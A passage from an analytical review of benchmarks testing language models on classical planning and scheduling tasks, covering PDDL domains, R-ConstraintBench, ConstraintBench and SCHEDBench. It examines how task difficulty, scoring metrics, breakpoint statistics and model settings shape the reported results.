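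| Sokoban | Push boxes to marked squares | 22 | 15 | 15 |
| Miconic | Take passengers to their floors by lift | 45 | 35 | 36 |
| Rovers | Coordinate vehicles that collect samples and images | 34 | 14 | 16 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all three planners in four domains and lost to the best of them in the other four. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, eight more than Gemini solved.

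The failures on Miconic are the most informative because its tasks can be solved without search. The lift can go to each passenger in turn, let them in, go to their floor and let them out. All three planners solved every task, but Gemini failed on nine, probably because the plans are long. The largest tasks have up to 470 passengers, so this routine can take 1,880 actions, and even a small chance of error per action adds up over such a plan, as it does in Tower of Hanoi. Still, GPT-5 produced a valid Miconic plan with 1,729 actions, so long plans don't always lead to failure.

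Spanner shows the reverse. In the usual version of this domain, the worker can only walk forward and each spanner works once, so the worker has to pick up enough spanners on the way to the gate. This is easy for a person to work out, and apparently for the models too. Many planners, including LAMA, guide their search with estimates that ignore what actions undo, so the estimates don't account for the worker being unable to go back for a missed spanner. LAMA solved 15 of the 45 tasks.

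Sokoban depends much more on search, because boxes can't be pulled, so one pushed into a corner stays there. The models and the planners all solved fewer than half of these tasks. The widest gap is in Rovers, and Corrêa and colleagues do not explain it.

The number of actions in a plan is a poor measure of difficulty across domains like these. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) points out that long plans in Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, repeat a simple pattern, while short Blocksworld plans can involve goals that interfere with each other. The study appeared in October 2026 but tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are about two years old. No comparable test appears to cover a model released after mid-2026, so the best current models may do better than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

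### Recognising a domain in disguise

When the names in the tasks were replaced with random ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6 percent fewer tasks, GPT-5 26 percent fewer and R1 41 percent fewer. Gemini generally wrote more reasoning on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

A model could do well on disguised tasks by recognising the domain behind them. Corrêa and colleagues checked Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning for this. The model consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, for instance by noticing that the rules described boxes pushed around a grid. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

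After the renaming, Gemini solved seven fewer tasks in the four domains it recognised (97, down from 104) and seven fewer in the four it did not (134, down from 141). If recognition explained its good results, the drop should have been larger in the unrecognised domains. A model might recognise a domain without writing it down, but the equal losses suggest that Gemini can work from unfamiliar rules. GPT-5's larger drop shows that not every leading model could do this yet.

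### One planning ability or two

A model needs to apply each action correctly and, in some domains, explore what the actions can lead to. Huang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (July 2026) that these are separate abilities and that only the first improves as models grow. They used eight types of questions about planning tasks, 1,040 questions in all. Some ask which actions are possible now or what an action would change. Others ask whether a fact can ever become true, or ask for a *landmark*, a fact that must hold at some point in every valid plan.

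Huang and colleagues fitted several statistical models to the pattern of right and wrong answers. The one that best balanced accuracy and simplicity gives language model $i$ two ability scores, $\theta_{i1}$ and $\theta_{i2}$, and question $j$ two difficulty scores, $b_{j1}$ and $b_{j2}$. The chance of a correct answer is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_{i1} - b_{j1})\,\sigma(\theta_{i2} - b_{j2}),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the two probabilities multiply, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. A language model with a 95 percent chance on the first part and 10 percent on the second gets the question right less than 10 percent of the time.

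Huang and colleagues call the first ability *operational reasoning*. It mostly concerns individual actions and their results, and it improved with larger models and longer written reasoning. The second, *structural enumeration*, concerns what is reachable over the whole task, and it hardly changed. The two abilities roughly correspond to carrying out rules and searching.

To test this interpretation, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of what could be reached in each task. Its accuracy in judging whether a fact could become true rose from 56.9 to 70.0 percent. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, its accuracy fell to 35.4 percent, mostly because the program described or explored the task incorrectly.

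Missing enumeration does not explain every weak result that Huang and colleagues assign to the second ability. For landmarks, accuracy barely changed with the complete list (52.3 percent, compared with 53.8 without it), but it rose to 65.4 percent with a general method that lets the model learn from notes on earlier attempts.

The models tested had at most 27 billion parameters and answered questions about plans instead of writing them, so the leading commercial models may not share this weakness. Good scores in Miconic or Blocksworld would not show whether they do, since a simple routine produces a valid plan in both without exploring alternatives.

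### Time limits, cost and guarantees

How language models compare with planners depends on how much time the planners get. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a much more one-sided result in *SafeGen-LLM* than Corrêa and colleagues do. GPT-5.2 solved all 48 tasks in Blocksworld and all 48 in Grippers, a version of the ball-carrying domain. The planner OPTIC solved 22 in Blocksworld and 31 in Grippers, and Fast Downward solved 13 and 7.

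The planners had only 300 seconds, a sixth of the time allowed in the larger study, and Fan and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that would be hard for them. They don't report the task sizes or their Fast Downward settings. The settings matter because Fast Downward is a collection of search methods, and LAMA is one way of running it. OPTIC is designed for tasks with durations and preferences, so it is an odd choice for plain Blocksworld. GPT-5.2 took about 102 seconds on average, so a one-minute limit would probably have lowered its score a lot. The test shows that GPT-5.2 can solve some tasks that two general planners failed to solve in five minutes, but it is weak evidence that the model plans better.

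When a planner solves a task, it usually takes far less time, money and computing power than a language model. In the 2024 test, o1-preview averaged 40 seconds per ordinary Blocksworld task and cost about $42 per hundred tasks. Fast Downward solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. Corrêa and colleagues' planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-card memory. The researchers estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy, even where they solve as many tasks.

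These comparisons leave out the work of writing the PDDL files, because the researchers already had them. A company that wants to use a planner must first describe its operation formally. Language models can also read ordinary descriptions, an advantage the 360 tasks did not measure.

A conventional planner is *sound* if every plan it returns is valid, and *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. A language model is neither. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to give a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and someone without a validator could not reliably tell which ones. VAL can reject an invalid plan but can't supply a valid one. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) argues that a cheaper model paired with a verifier can sometimes match o1 at much lower cost, and that any plan the verifier accepts is guaranteed to be correct.

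### Shortest plans, extra rules and time

Any valid plan counted as a solution on all 360 tasks. Corrêa and colleagues say that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be optimal. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) seem at first to contradict this in the abstract of *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, where they write that language models track the optimal limit with "near-perfect precision" on Blocksworld tasks where conventional planners fail.

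Those tasks have a special structure. Most involve choosing one block from each of several towers and stacking the chosen blocks in a given order. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of chosen blocks and $d(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of block $b$, the shortest plan has

$$\sum_{b \in \mathcal{T}} 2\,d(b) + 2(|\mathcal{T}| - 1)$$

actions. Each block in the way takes two actions to remove, and each chosen block except the lowest takes two to stack. In the simplest example, one chosen block has seven others on top of it and the second has three, so the shortest plan has 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions. The planner only has to clear the chosen blocks and stack them, with no alternatives to compare. Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens per action on the plans it got right, which is what one would expect from a model carrying out a procedure.

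Its results were also less precise than the abstract suggests. On a series with up to 220 chosen blocks, it solved about 58 percent of the tasks, but only 21 percent optimally. When Bohnet and colleagues put two chosen blocks in each tower, the share solved stayed about the same, but only 10 percent of the plans were optimal, and valid plans were typically 25 to 35 percent too long. The conventional planners had only 60 seconds, and one that guarantees a shortest plan if it finishes solved none of the tasks in that time.

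Operational plans often have to follow rules along the way as well as reach a goal. Fan and colleagues added such rules to small tasks, for example requiring one block to be on the table before another is put there. GPT-5 Nano, a small version of GPT-5, solved only 18 percent of these Blocksworld tasks, even though they had just three to six blocks. Qwen3-14B, an open model, improved from 2 to 88 percent after the researchers trained it on similar tasks and rewarded plans that VAL accepted. The test tasks were in the same size range as the training tasks, so the gain may not carry over to larger ones.

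Corrêa and colleagues also left out temporal planning, in which actions take time and can overlap, and numeric planning, which tracks quantities such as fuel. The two-rack move depends on durations and capacities throughout, so a plan can put every step in a sensible order and still miss a deadline by two minutes.

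## Project scheduling with accumulating constraints

Durations and capacities are central to *R-ConstraintBench*, the August 2025 scheduling test that the two-rack move comes from. Jain and Wetter generated 12,000 projects, asked nine language models to schedule them, and recorded how often a schedule followed every rule. They concluded that the best models can handle long lists of rules about which job comes first, but that the share of valid schedules falls sharply when different kinds of rules interact. Their results support that conclusion for some models but contradict it for the two strongest.

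Both authors work at Labelbox, a San Francisco company that supplies training data and expert evaluators to AI developers. Labelbox's *Announcing R-ConstraintBench* (2025) ends with an offer to help customers create training datasets built around such constraints. The company therefore benefits from finding weaknesses that more training data might fix. A program checked every schedule, so this interest doesn't make the scores wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at the interpretation.

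### One more rule per level

Every project has the same ordering and capacity conditions as the rack example. The generator sorts the jobs into two to five layers and adds *precedence rules*, each requiring a job in an earlier layer to finish before a job in a later layer starts. Because jobs wait only for jobs in earlier layers, no job can end up waiting for itself.

Level 1 has one precedence rule, level 2 has two, and so on up to level 200. Before adding a rule, the generator checks that the existing rules don't already imply it. For example, it rejects "A before C" if A must already precede B and B must precede C.

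In 8,000 of the projects, these are the only rules that matter. Another 2,000 projects, the mixed set, have five layers and three further kinds of rules, each applied with a probability of 75 percent:

| Rule | Condition |
|---|---|
| Downtime | $c_r(t) = 0$ while resource $r$ is unavailable |
| Time window | $s_i \ge e_i$ and $s_i + p_i \le d_i$, where $e_i$ is the earliest start and $d_i$ the deadline |
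| Exclusion | $s_i + p_i \le s_j$ or $s_j + p_j \le s_i$, so one job ends before the other starts |

In the last 2,000 projects, the same kinds of rules describe a data centre move, as in the two-rack example. Jain and Wetter label this set "real-world" in their results, but they generated it, as they did the other projects, and elsewhere call it illustrative.

Each level of each set has ten projects. A model received one prompt with all the rules and had to return a complete schedule. It could not use tools, get feedback or try again. All nine models were out by August 2025, and the newest was GPT-5.

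### Three measures and the main results

The *feasibility rate* at level $k$, written $F(k)$, is the share of the ten projects for which the model's schedule satisfies every rule. To summarise all $K = 200$ levels in one number, Jain and Wetter use a weighted area under the curve, or WAUC:

$$\text{WAUC} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{2k}{K(K+1)}\,F(k).$$

The weights add up to 1 and are proportional to the level, so level 200 counts 200 times as much as level 1. Levels 101 to 200 make up about 75 percent of the score, so a model that solved only the first 100 levels would score about 0.25.

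The *breakpoint* is the first level at which the feasibility rate is below 70 percent, meaning six or fewer successes in ten projects. The table shows it in brackets beside each WAUC, and ">200" means the rate never fell below 70 percent.

| Model | Five layers, precedence only | Mixed set | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.956 (>200) | 0.924 (>200) | 0.661 (95) |
| o3 | 0.886 (>200) | 0.931 (>200) | 0.214 (49) |
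| Grok 4 | 0.982 (>200) | 0.183 (40) | 0.483 (61) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.899 (199) | 0.289 (50) | 0.282 (50) |
| o4-mini | 0.608 (100) | 0.259 (25) | 0.028 (16) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.333 (39) | 0.028 (6) | 0.010 (1) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.064 (41) | 0.017 (12) | 0.023 (13) |
| Qwen3 | 0.041 (22) | 0.003 (6) | 0.006 (4) |
| GPT-4o | 0.014 (18) | 0.006 (1) | 0.000 (1) |

Jain and Wetter list the version of the model they call o3 as o3-pro. They rank the models by the average of the last two columns, which puts GPT-5 first with 0.792 and o3 second with 0.572.

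The four best models solved about 95 percent or more of the precedence-only projects. These projects need no search, since a program can put the jobs in a valid order in linear time, so any failure on them is an execution error. Even finding the shortest schedule is easy when resources are unlimited. *Fifty years of research on resource constrained project scheduling explored* (2025) recounts how researchers in the 1950s did this in polynomial time by finding the longest chain of dependent jobs.

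The four weakest models had later breakpoints with five layers than with two. Claude 4 Sonnet's, for example, was level 4 with two layers, 28 with three, 32 with four and 39 with five. Only o4-mini clearly got worse; its breakpoint fell from 195 to 100. These results broadly support half of Jain and Wetter's conclusion, namely that project depth is not the main problem.

### Does interaction cause the failures?

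The other half of the conclusion fits Grok 4 best. Its score on five-layer projects fell from 0.982 to 0.183 when the other kinds of rules were added, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.899 to 0.289. But GPT-5's score hardly changed, and o3's rose slightly. These are the two strongest models, so combining several kinds of rules can't be a general barrier.

The test doesn't isolate interaction for Grok 4 either, because Jain and Wetter only added the three kinds of rules together. If each kind alone lowered a model's success rate to 90 percent, and the effects were independent, all three together would lower it to about 73 percent without any interaction. Demonstrating interaction would require testing each kind separately and finding that models did much worse with the combination than the separate results predict.

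Jain and Wetter's verifier also sorted the failures by the kind of rule broken:

| Model | Precedence | Exclusion | Time window | Resource or downtime | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.4% | 7.0% | 8.9% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| o3 | 93.7% | 1.0% | 3.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4 | 38.5% | 48.4% | 3.1% | 8.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 45.4% | 3.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| o4-mini | 70.7% | 18.8% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.5% |
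| Claude 4 Sonnet | 41.6% | 23.2% | 12.1% | 11.0% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.8% | 17.5% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3 | 56.8% | 19.7% | 6.8% | 11.2% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 64.8% | 10.2% | 11.2% | 6.5% | 7.3% |

The two strongest models mostly broke precedence rules, the only kind already present in the easy projects. Most of o3's failures must come from the data centre set, since it solved at least seven of ten mixed projects at every level. It plausibly lost track of the growing list of rules linking one rack to another, which would be an execution error.

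The table is not enough to confirm this. A model might start a job too early in order to meet a deadline, and the verifier would report a broken precedence rule. Precedence rules also far outnumber downtimes at high levels, so a model equally likely to break any rule would still break more precedence rules. Jain and Wetter do not give separate error tables for the mixed and data centre sets, and they print only one failed schedule, without naming the model that produced it.

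Grok 4 and Gemini had a different weakness. Almost half of their errors were overlaps between jobs that the prompt listed as exclusive. This may partly explain why Grok 4 did better on the data centre projects, an improvement that Jain and Wetter attribute to realistic combinations of constraints. In the two-rack example, all five exclusions are between jobs that need the only forklift, so any schedule that respects the forklift's capacity also satisfies the exclusions. The mixed projects have far more exclusions, and most of them don't follow from a capacity limit in this way. This can't be the full explanation, however, because Gemini had the same weakness and did no better on the data centre projects.

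### What changes from one level to the next

Labelbox's announcement describes each level as adding one more binding constraint, but the sample prompts in Jain and Wetter's appendix show that much more changes. One has eight jobs, 10 precedence rules and 21 exclusions, while another has 12 jobs, 26 precedence rules and 49 exclusions. In each case, the exclusions cover about three-quarters of all possible pairs of jobs. The 75 percent probability evidently applies to every pair, so a thirteenth job would add about nine exclusions.

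Jain and Wetter don't state how many jobs each level has, but the number must grow. Twelve jobs form only 66 pairs, too few for 200 precedence rules. If rules can link only jobs in different layers, a five-layer project needs at least 23 jobs to reach level 200. At the same 75 percent rate, that project would have about 190 exclusions. The prompt also gets longer, and each precedence rule appears twice in the samples, beside the job and in a separate list.

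A falling success rate could therefore come from more jobs, more exclusions, a longer prompt or the extra precedence rules. To separate these causes, an experimenter could keep the jobs fixed and add rules, or keep the rules fixed and add jobs that don't affect the others.

The level also means different things in the two harder sets. The two-rack example has nine precedence rules, four within each rack and one between the racks, but it is at level 1 because only the rule between the racks counts toward the level. A level-200 move needs at least five racks, since the 20 jobs of four racks form only 190 pairs. Grok 4's breakpoints of 40 and 61 therefore do not measure the same amount of difficulty, and neither do o3's.

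Many of the rules are redundant. The generator checks a new precedence rule against the existing ones, but the samples suggest that it doesn't check whether the new rule makes an older one redundant. In the 12-job sample, the rule that job 7 must precede job 10 is redundant because job 7 must precede job 4 and job 4 must precede job 10. Eight of the 26 precedence rules are redundant in this way. Of the 49 exclusions, 28 are redundant because they concern jobs that already have to run one after the other. Altogether, 36 of the 75 rules could be removed without making any additional schedule valid.

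### More rules do not always mean more search

Rules that do rule something out can make planning easier. The precedence rules and exclusions in the 12-job sample leave only five pairs of jobs that could overlap, so the project is close to a single queue. In fact, running the jobs strictly one at a time works:

| Job | 5 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 11 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
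| Start | 0 | 5 | 17 | 21 | 29 | 36 | 39 | 42 | 47 | 50 | 54 | 56 |
| End | 5 | 15 | 21 | 29 | 36 | 37 | 42 | 47 | 50 | 54 | 56 | 60 |

The only tight deadline is job 1's, at time 47. A planner can meet it by running job 4 while the resource that job 2 needs is down. The two-rack example has fewer jobs and rules, but a sensible-looking choice about the convoy leads to a missed deadline much later. These two samples show that the number of rules doesn't reliably indicate how much search a problem needs, though they are too few to show that the data centre projects generally need more.

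Without deadlines, projects like these would need no search. A planner could wait until the last downtime had ended and every earliest start had passed, then run the jobs one at a time in an order that respects the precedence rules. In the samples, each job uses one unit of each resource it needs, so this plan would satisfy every capacity limit and exclusion and could fail only by missing a deadline. Povéda and Teichteil-Koenigsbuch, in *On the use of ML and LLM for hard scheduling problems*, likewise consider feasible plans easier to find in classical project scheduling than in a version that limits how long one job may lag behind another.

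Yet time-window violations, which include missed deadlines, are only 3 to 12 percent of the errors in Jain and Wetter's table. A planner that stopped searching too early but still followed the other rules would produce late schedules, like the one in the rack example that ends two minutes late. The models usually broke rules they could have satisfied by taking more time. This suggests execution error more than search failure, although a model could also have broken those rules while trying to meet a deadline.

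The prompt may have encouraged such mistakes. In the sample with eight jobs, the instruction is to produce a feasible schedule that also minimises the total duration, but Jain and Wetter scored only feasibility. A model that followed the instruction would try to run jobs at the same time, and each overlap could break an exclusion or a capacity limit. A model that overlapped fewer jobs and produced longer schedules could have scored better.

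Earlier work on project scheduling also suggests that difficulty may not rise steadily with the number of rules. *The Complexity Landscape of Resource-Constrained Scheduling* notes that the problem remains NP-complete even with a single resource and no precedence rules. As resources become scarcer, projects can go from easy to hard and back to easy, much as random formulas do when clauses accumulate. *Characterization and Generation of a General Class of Resource-Constrained Project Scheduling Problems* found that the classic test instances of its day were very easy and that much smaller ones could be hard.

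Jain and Wetter removed unsolvable projects, which may also keep difficulty from increasing steadily across levels. If random deadlines become harder to meet as jobs and rules accumulate, the projects that remain at high levels will tend to have looser deadlines. WAUC gives the highest levels the most weight on the assumption that they are the hardest. They may be the hardest for language models, which have more to read and write there, but nobody has shown that they require the most search.

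### How much of a breakpoint is chance

With only ten projects per level, the breakpoint depends heavily on luck. Suppose a model's true success rate is 90 percent at every level, so that it never gets worse. The chance $c$ that it solves six or fewer of ten projects is about 1.3 percent. Over 200 levels, the chance that this happens at least once is

$$1 - (1 - c)^{200} \approx 0.92.$$

Such a model would very probably get a breakpoint, with a 50% chance of getting it by about level 54. A reader would then wrongly conclude that the model's performance had declined at the breakpoint.

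| True success rate at every level | Chance of six or fewer at one level | Chance of a breakpoint within 200 levels | Level by which a breakpoint is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.1% | almost 100% | 6 |
| 90% | 1.3% | 92% | 54 |
| 93% | 0.4% | 51% | 194 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 19% | beyond 200 |

Two models that both succeed 93 percent of the time could easily differ by chance in whether they have a breakpoint. o3 and GPT-5 scored close to 93 percent on the mixed set, so it was partly luck that neither had a breakpoint there. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the opposite luck. It never fell below 70 percent on precedence-only projects with two, three or four layers, but it has a breakpoint of 199 with five. That breakpoint is almost no evidence of its limits.

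The WAUC helps to distinguish a real collapse from a chance poor result at one level. GPT-5 stayed between 70 and 100 percent on the data centre projects up to level 94. For its WAUC to reach 0.661, its average from level 95 onward, weighted the same way, must have been between 56 and 65 percent. The same calculation for o3 gives only 17 to 18 percent from its breakpoint of 49 onward. So o3 did collapse on these projects, whereas GPT-5 still solved more than half of the later ones by this weighted average, though Jain and Wetter report that its success rate fell toward the end.

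A model could also have a low breakpoint but a good overall record, or fail two or three projects at every level and never get a breakpoint. A model with a steady 80 percent success rate would produce one unusable schedule in five, starting at the first level. Jain and Wetter chose the 70 percent limit partly to allow for occasional formatting errors, and many operations would need a stricter one. Estimating a threshold reliably requires more instances at each level and a curve fitted across levels.

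### Impossible projects and newer models

The screening left only solvable projects, so Jain and Wetter's results cannot show whether a model would detect that a project has too few cranes to meet its deadline, or would return a schedule that breaks a rule without any warning. This matters because many models classified unsatisfiable formulas as satisfiable, and reasoning models sometimes classified colourable graphs as impossible to colour.

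The public results do not include newer models. The leaderboard page, Labelbox's *ConstraintBench*, lists its last update as August 21, 2025. Labelbox's *Leaderboards* shows the same date and the original nine models, although the company updated two of its other rankings in March 2026.

A separate benchmark with the same name includes newer models. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 200 optimisation problems to solve without a solver, including 20 in project planning. GPT-5.2 produced feasible plans for five of the 20, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for two each, GPT-5.2-pro for one, and o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro Preview for none. The average was 8.3 percent. These scores are much lower than GPT-5's on the other benchmark, but the tasks and prompts differ, so the comparison can't show whether models got better or worse.

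Most of the 1,412 violations in project planning came from giving jobs too little time, an error that appeared in nearly every task. The same six models averaged 76.7 percent on job-shop scheduling, where they also had to respect durations and the order of operations. Tso and colleagues conclude that the models systematically misunderstood how durations worked in the project tasks.

A difference in how days are counted could produce this pattern. If a three-day job starts on day 1, many people would say it finishes on day 3, but a verifier that subtracts the start from the finish would count only two days. Tso and colleagues do not say whether this happened. If it did, the low score would mostly reflect an ambiguous convention, and defining the finish day in the prompt could raise the score without any improvement in planning.

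## Nurse rosters, timetables and job shops described in ordinary language

Jain and Wetter generated their own projects, so nobody can compare their scores with results on the instances that scheduling researchers have shared for decades. In *SCHEDBench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) rewrote 1,132 instances from standard libraries as prose and asked 13 language models to write the schedules directly. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced a valid schedule for 55.9 percent of them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview came second with 29.5 percent, and the average was 15.2 percent.

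### Standard instances in prose

The instances cover several kinds of problem. In a *job shop*, each job is a fixed sequence of steps, each step needs a particular machine for a set time, and a machine handles one step at a time. *Single-mode* project scheduling has precedence rules and limited resources, like Jain and Wetter's projects, but no deadlines. In the *multi-mode* version, the planner also chooses how to carry out each activity, for example quickly with a large crew or slowly with a small one. The rest are nurse rosters from two collections, INRC and NSPLib, and university timetables from a 2007 competition.

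A program wrote the prompts from templates, varying the sentences, the order of the rules and the theme, so a machine might be described as a paint booth or a film-editing suite. Two annotators compared 100 of the prompts with the original instances and found no errors in meaning. Each model had one attempt per instance and no tools. A second program checked the answers against every hard constraint.

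| Problem | Instances | GPT-5.5, easy | GPT-5.5, medium | GPT-5.5, hard | Average of 13 models, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job shop | 262 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 14.5% |
| Multi-mode projects | 300 | 82% | 57% | 31% | 17.5% |
| Single-mode projects | 400 | 57% | 23% | 4% | 3.5% |
| Nurse rosters, NSPLib | 80 | 100% | 85% | 88% | 29.2% |
| Nurse rosters, INRC | 69 | 97% | 67% | 0% | 63.1% |
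| University timetables | 21 | 14% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |

The overall score depends heavily on the mix of problem types, since more than a third of the instances are single-mode projects. The number of constraints does not explain the spread in scores. The job shops average 696 constraints and the timetables only 157.

### Valid schedules that need no search

"Hard" means something different in each row. For job shops, it mostly reflects how much trouble solvers have had finding the shortest schedule and proving that it is the shortest. Finding a valid schedule is easy, because a planner can run every step of the first job, then every step of the second, and so on, so that no machine ever has two steps at once.

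In one of the job shops, ten film scenes each pass through five stations, such as a sound stage and an editing suite. Running the steps one at a time gives a valid schedule of 2,507 hours, and the planner only has to add up their durations. The best known schedule takes 590 hours.

The same approach works for single-mode projects if the order respects the precedence rules, much as it would for Jain and Wetter's projects if they had no deadlines. Yet GPT-5.5 produced valid schedules for only 4 percent of the hard projects, which have 90 or 120 activities. These failures don't show that the model is poor at search, because finding a valid schedule doesn't require search.

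Multi-mode projects are different because some of their resources are *non-renewable*, such as a budget or a stock of parts that has to last the whole project. Running activities one at a time therefore cannot fix a plan that overspends. If the budget is the only non-renewable resource, the planner can choose the cheapest mode for every activity. With two or more non-renewable resources, the mode that saves money may use too many parts, and just deciding whether any combination of modes is valid is NP-complete.

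GPT-5.5 still did better on the hard multi-mode projects (31 percent) than on the hard single-mode ones (4 percent), probably mainly because the hard multi-mode projects have only 30 activities. Single-mode projects with 30 activities are in the easy group, where GPT-5.5 scored 57 percent. Multi-mode projects were therefore harder at equal size, as their complexity would suggest. But their prompts also describe several versions of each activity, and the extra text could explain the difference too.

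Timetables have no safe fallback either, because every lecture has to fit into a fixed week, in a free room, without clashes for students or teachers. The 13 models produced three valid timetables in 273 attempts, two from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one from GPT-5.5. Some of the failures may well be search failures, but Sharma and Sharma do not report which rules the timetables broke.

The INRC rosters barely separated strong models from weak ones. Llama 3.3, an older open model, produced 44 valid rosters out of 69, the same number as GPT-5.5. Many of the rules are preferences, and breaking one adds a penalty but does not make the roster invalid. GPT-5.5 solved none of the 18 longest rosters, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that failed on every job shop, solved three. If these rosters were just too difficult, GPT-5.5 should have done at least as well. The stronger models may have misread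 the same rule, or there may be a flaw in the prompts or the checking program.

### How good the valid schedules were

When the problems were worded most plainly, half of GPT-5.5's valid schedules were within 4.3 percent of the best known solution, but the mean optimality gap was 747 percent. Sharma and Sharma conclude that most of the schedules were close to optimal and a few were extremely poor.

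Their figures suggest that the poor schedules were more than a few. Running a job shop one step at a time can easily produce a very large gap. If the shop has $m$ machines and $W$ hours of work in total, no schedule can be shorter than $W/m$, so the gap of a one-at-a-time schedule is at most

$$\frac{W - W/m}{W/m} = m - 1,$$

or 400 percent for five machines and 1,900 percent for twenty. In the film example, it is 325 percent.

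Sharma and Sharma do not give gaps for each kind of problem, but comparing models suggests that the large ones come from job shops and INRC rosters. On the full set, Qwen 3.5-27B produced 283 valid schedules and the larger Qwen 3.5-397B produced 275. Job shops and INRC rosters made up more than half of the smaller model's valid schedules but less than half of the larger model's. The median gap was 216 percent for the smaller model and 8 percent for the larger one. Across all 13 models, with either wording, the median gap was at least 100 percent whenever these two kinds of problem supplied more than half of the valid schedules, and lower otherwise.

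A rough calculation for GPT-5.5 suggests something similar. Its 633 valid schedules on the full set had a mean gap of 741 percent. If its 44 INRC rosters were about as poor as those of the weaker models, whose mean gaps were around 1,200 percent, its 257 job-shop schedules would need an average gap of about 1,600 percent to produce the overall mean. One would expect a gap of that size if the model ran most jobs one at a time in shops with 15 to 20 machines. A few very large outliers could also produce this mean, so the calculation isn't proof.

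If this explanation is right, the contrast between 100 percent on hard job shops and 4 percent on hard projects arose partly because GPT-5.5 apparently favoured safe schedules in job shops but tried for short ones in projects. Its overall median gap was 10.5 percent, so most of its valid project schedules must have been fairly short, with many activities overlapping. As in Jain and Wetter's test, the prompts asked for a short schedule, but the feasibility rate doesn't measure length. A company that only needs a valid plan might get one more often by asking for activities to run one at a time.

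### The same instance in other words

Sharma and Sharma tested whether the way a problem is described matters, since a dispatcher might list the same jobs in a different order or call a machine by another name. They presented 470 of the instances in several versions. The plain version kept the library's own names and order. Others changed only the order of the rules, only the theme or only the phrasing, and a final version changed all three. The correct answers were the same in every version.

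Many models had feasibility rates near zero, which left little room for a decline, so Sharma and Sharma also measured the *violation rate*, the number of broken hard constraints per assignment. To judge which shifts in that rate were meaningful, they took 150 instances and made three versions of each kind of change with different random seeds, for example three different shuffles of the rules. The shifts among those three versions formed a noise band. They counted an effect only if the median shift from the plain wording was clearly larger than the median shift within the band.

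Reordering the rules passed this test for five of the 13 models: Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4. Llama 4 Maverick's violation rate typically changed by 0.116 between the library's rule order and a shuffled one, compared with 0.075 between two shuffled orders. Changing the phrasing passed only for Llama 4 Maverick, and changing the theme passed for none of the models.

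Failing the test doesn't rule out an effect of wording, because the noise band itself comes from changes in wording. Qwen 3.5-122B's violation rate typically moved by 0.062 between the plain version and a themed one, but by 0.114 between two themes. A user would still see unstable results. Each prompt ran only once, so the band could also include variation unrelated to wording.

When each change was tested alone, GPT-5.5 had a median shift of zero, but its feasibility rate fell from 84.0 to 61.5 percent when all three were applied together, the largest fall of any model. The median can stay at zero when fewer than half of the instances are affected, so the tests of single changes could have missed an effect as large as this fall, which amounts to 22.5 percent of instances. Those tests therefore only weakly support Sharma and Sharma's remark that the strongest models are the least sensitive.

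Almost all of the fall came from project scheduling. GPT-5.5's rate dropped from 82 to 20 percent on single-mode projects and from 89 to 53 percent on multi-mode ones, but stayed at 98 percent on job shops. A likely reason is that the project library gives each activity a higher number than the activities it depends on, so a model that follows the numbers or the list order can't break a precedence rule. When the activities are renamed and the sentences shuffled, the model has to work out the order from statements scattered through the prompt. In job shops, the steps of each job are numbered in order in every version.

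Sharma and Sharma did not test this explanation. If it is right, part of the plain score came from a convenience that real project descriptions may lack. Similarly, Llama 3.3's success on the pigeonhole formulas in Verma's test depended on their standard form.

### Why GPT-5.4 scored so much lower than GPT-5.5

GPT-5.4 came out less than two months before GPT-5.5 but produced valid schedules for only 3.7 percent of the full set, the lowest score of all. Much of the difference probably comes from the settings. Sharma and Sharma left these at their defaults, and their prompt told each model to begin with the first line of the schedule and write nothing else.

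OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.4* lists that model's default reasoning effort as "none", and OpenAI's model page *GPT-5.5* lists "medium" for the newer model. So GPT-5.5 could probably work through a schedule in hidden text before answering, while GPT-5.4 had to write each start time without any working. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini, which also defaults to "none" according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 mini* page, scored 4.3 percent. GPT-5.4 did much better when it could write code for a solver.

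Sharma and Sharma do not list the effort each model used, so this explanation is an inference. They report a temperature of 0, which makes a model always choose its most likely next token. GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature setting only when its effort is "none", which fits the explanation. But if GPT-5.5 has the same restriction, it cannot have run at both temperature 0 and medium effort, so part of the description must be wrong for that model.

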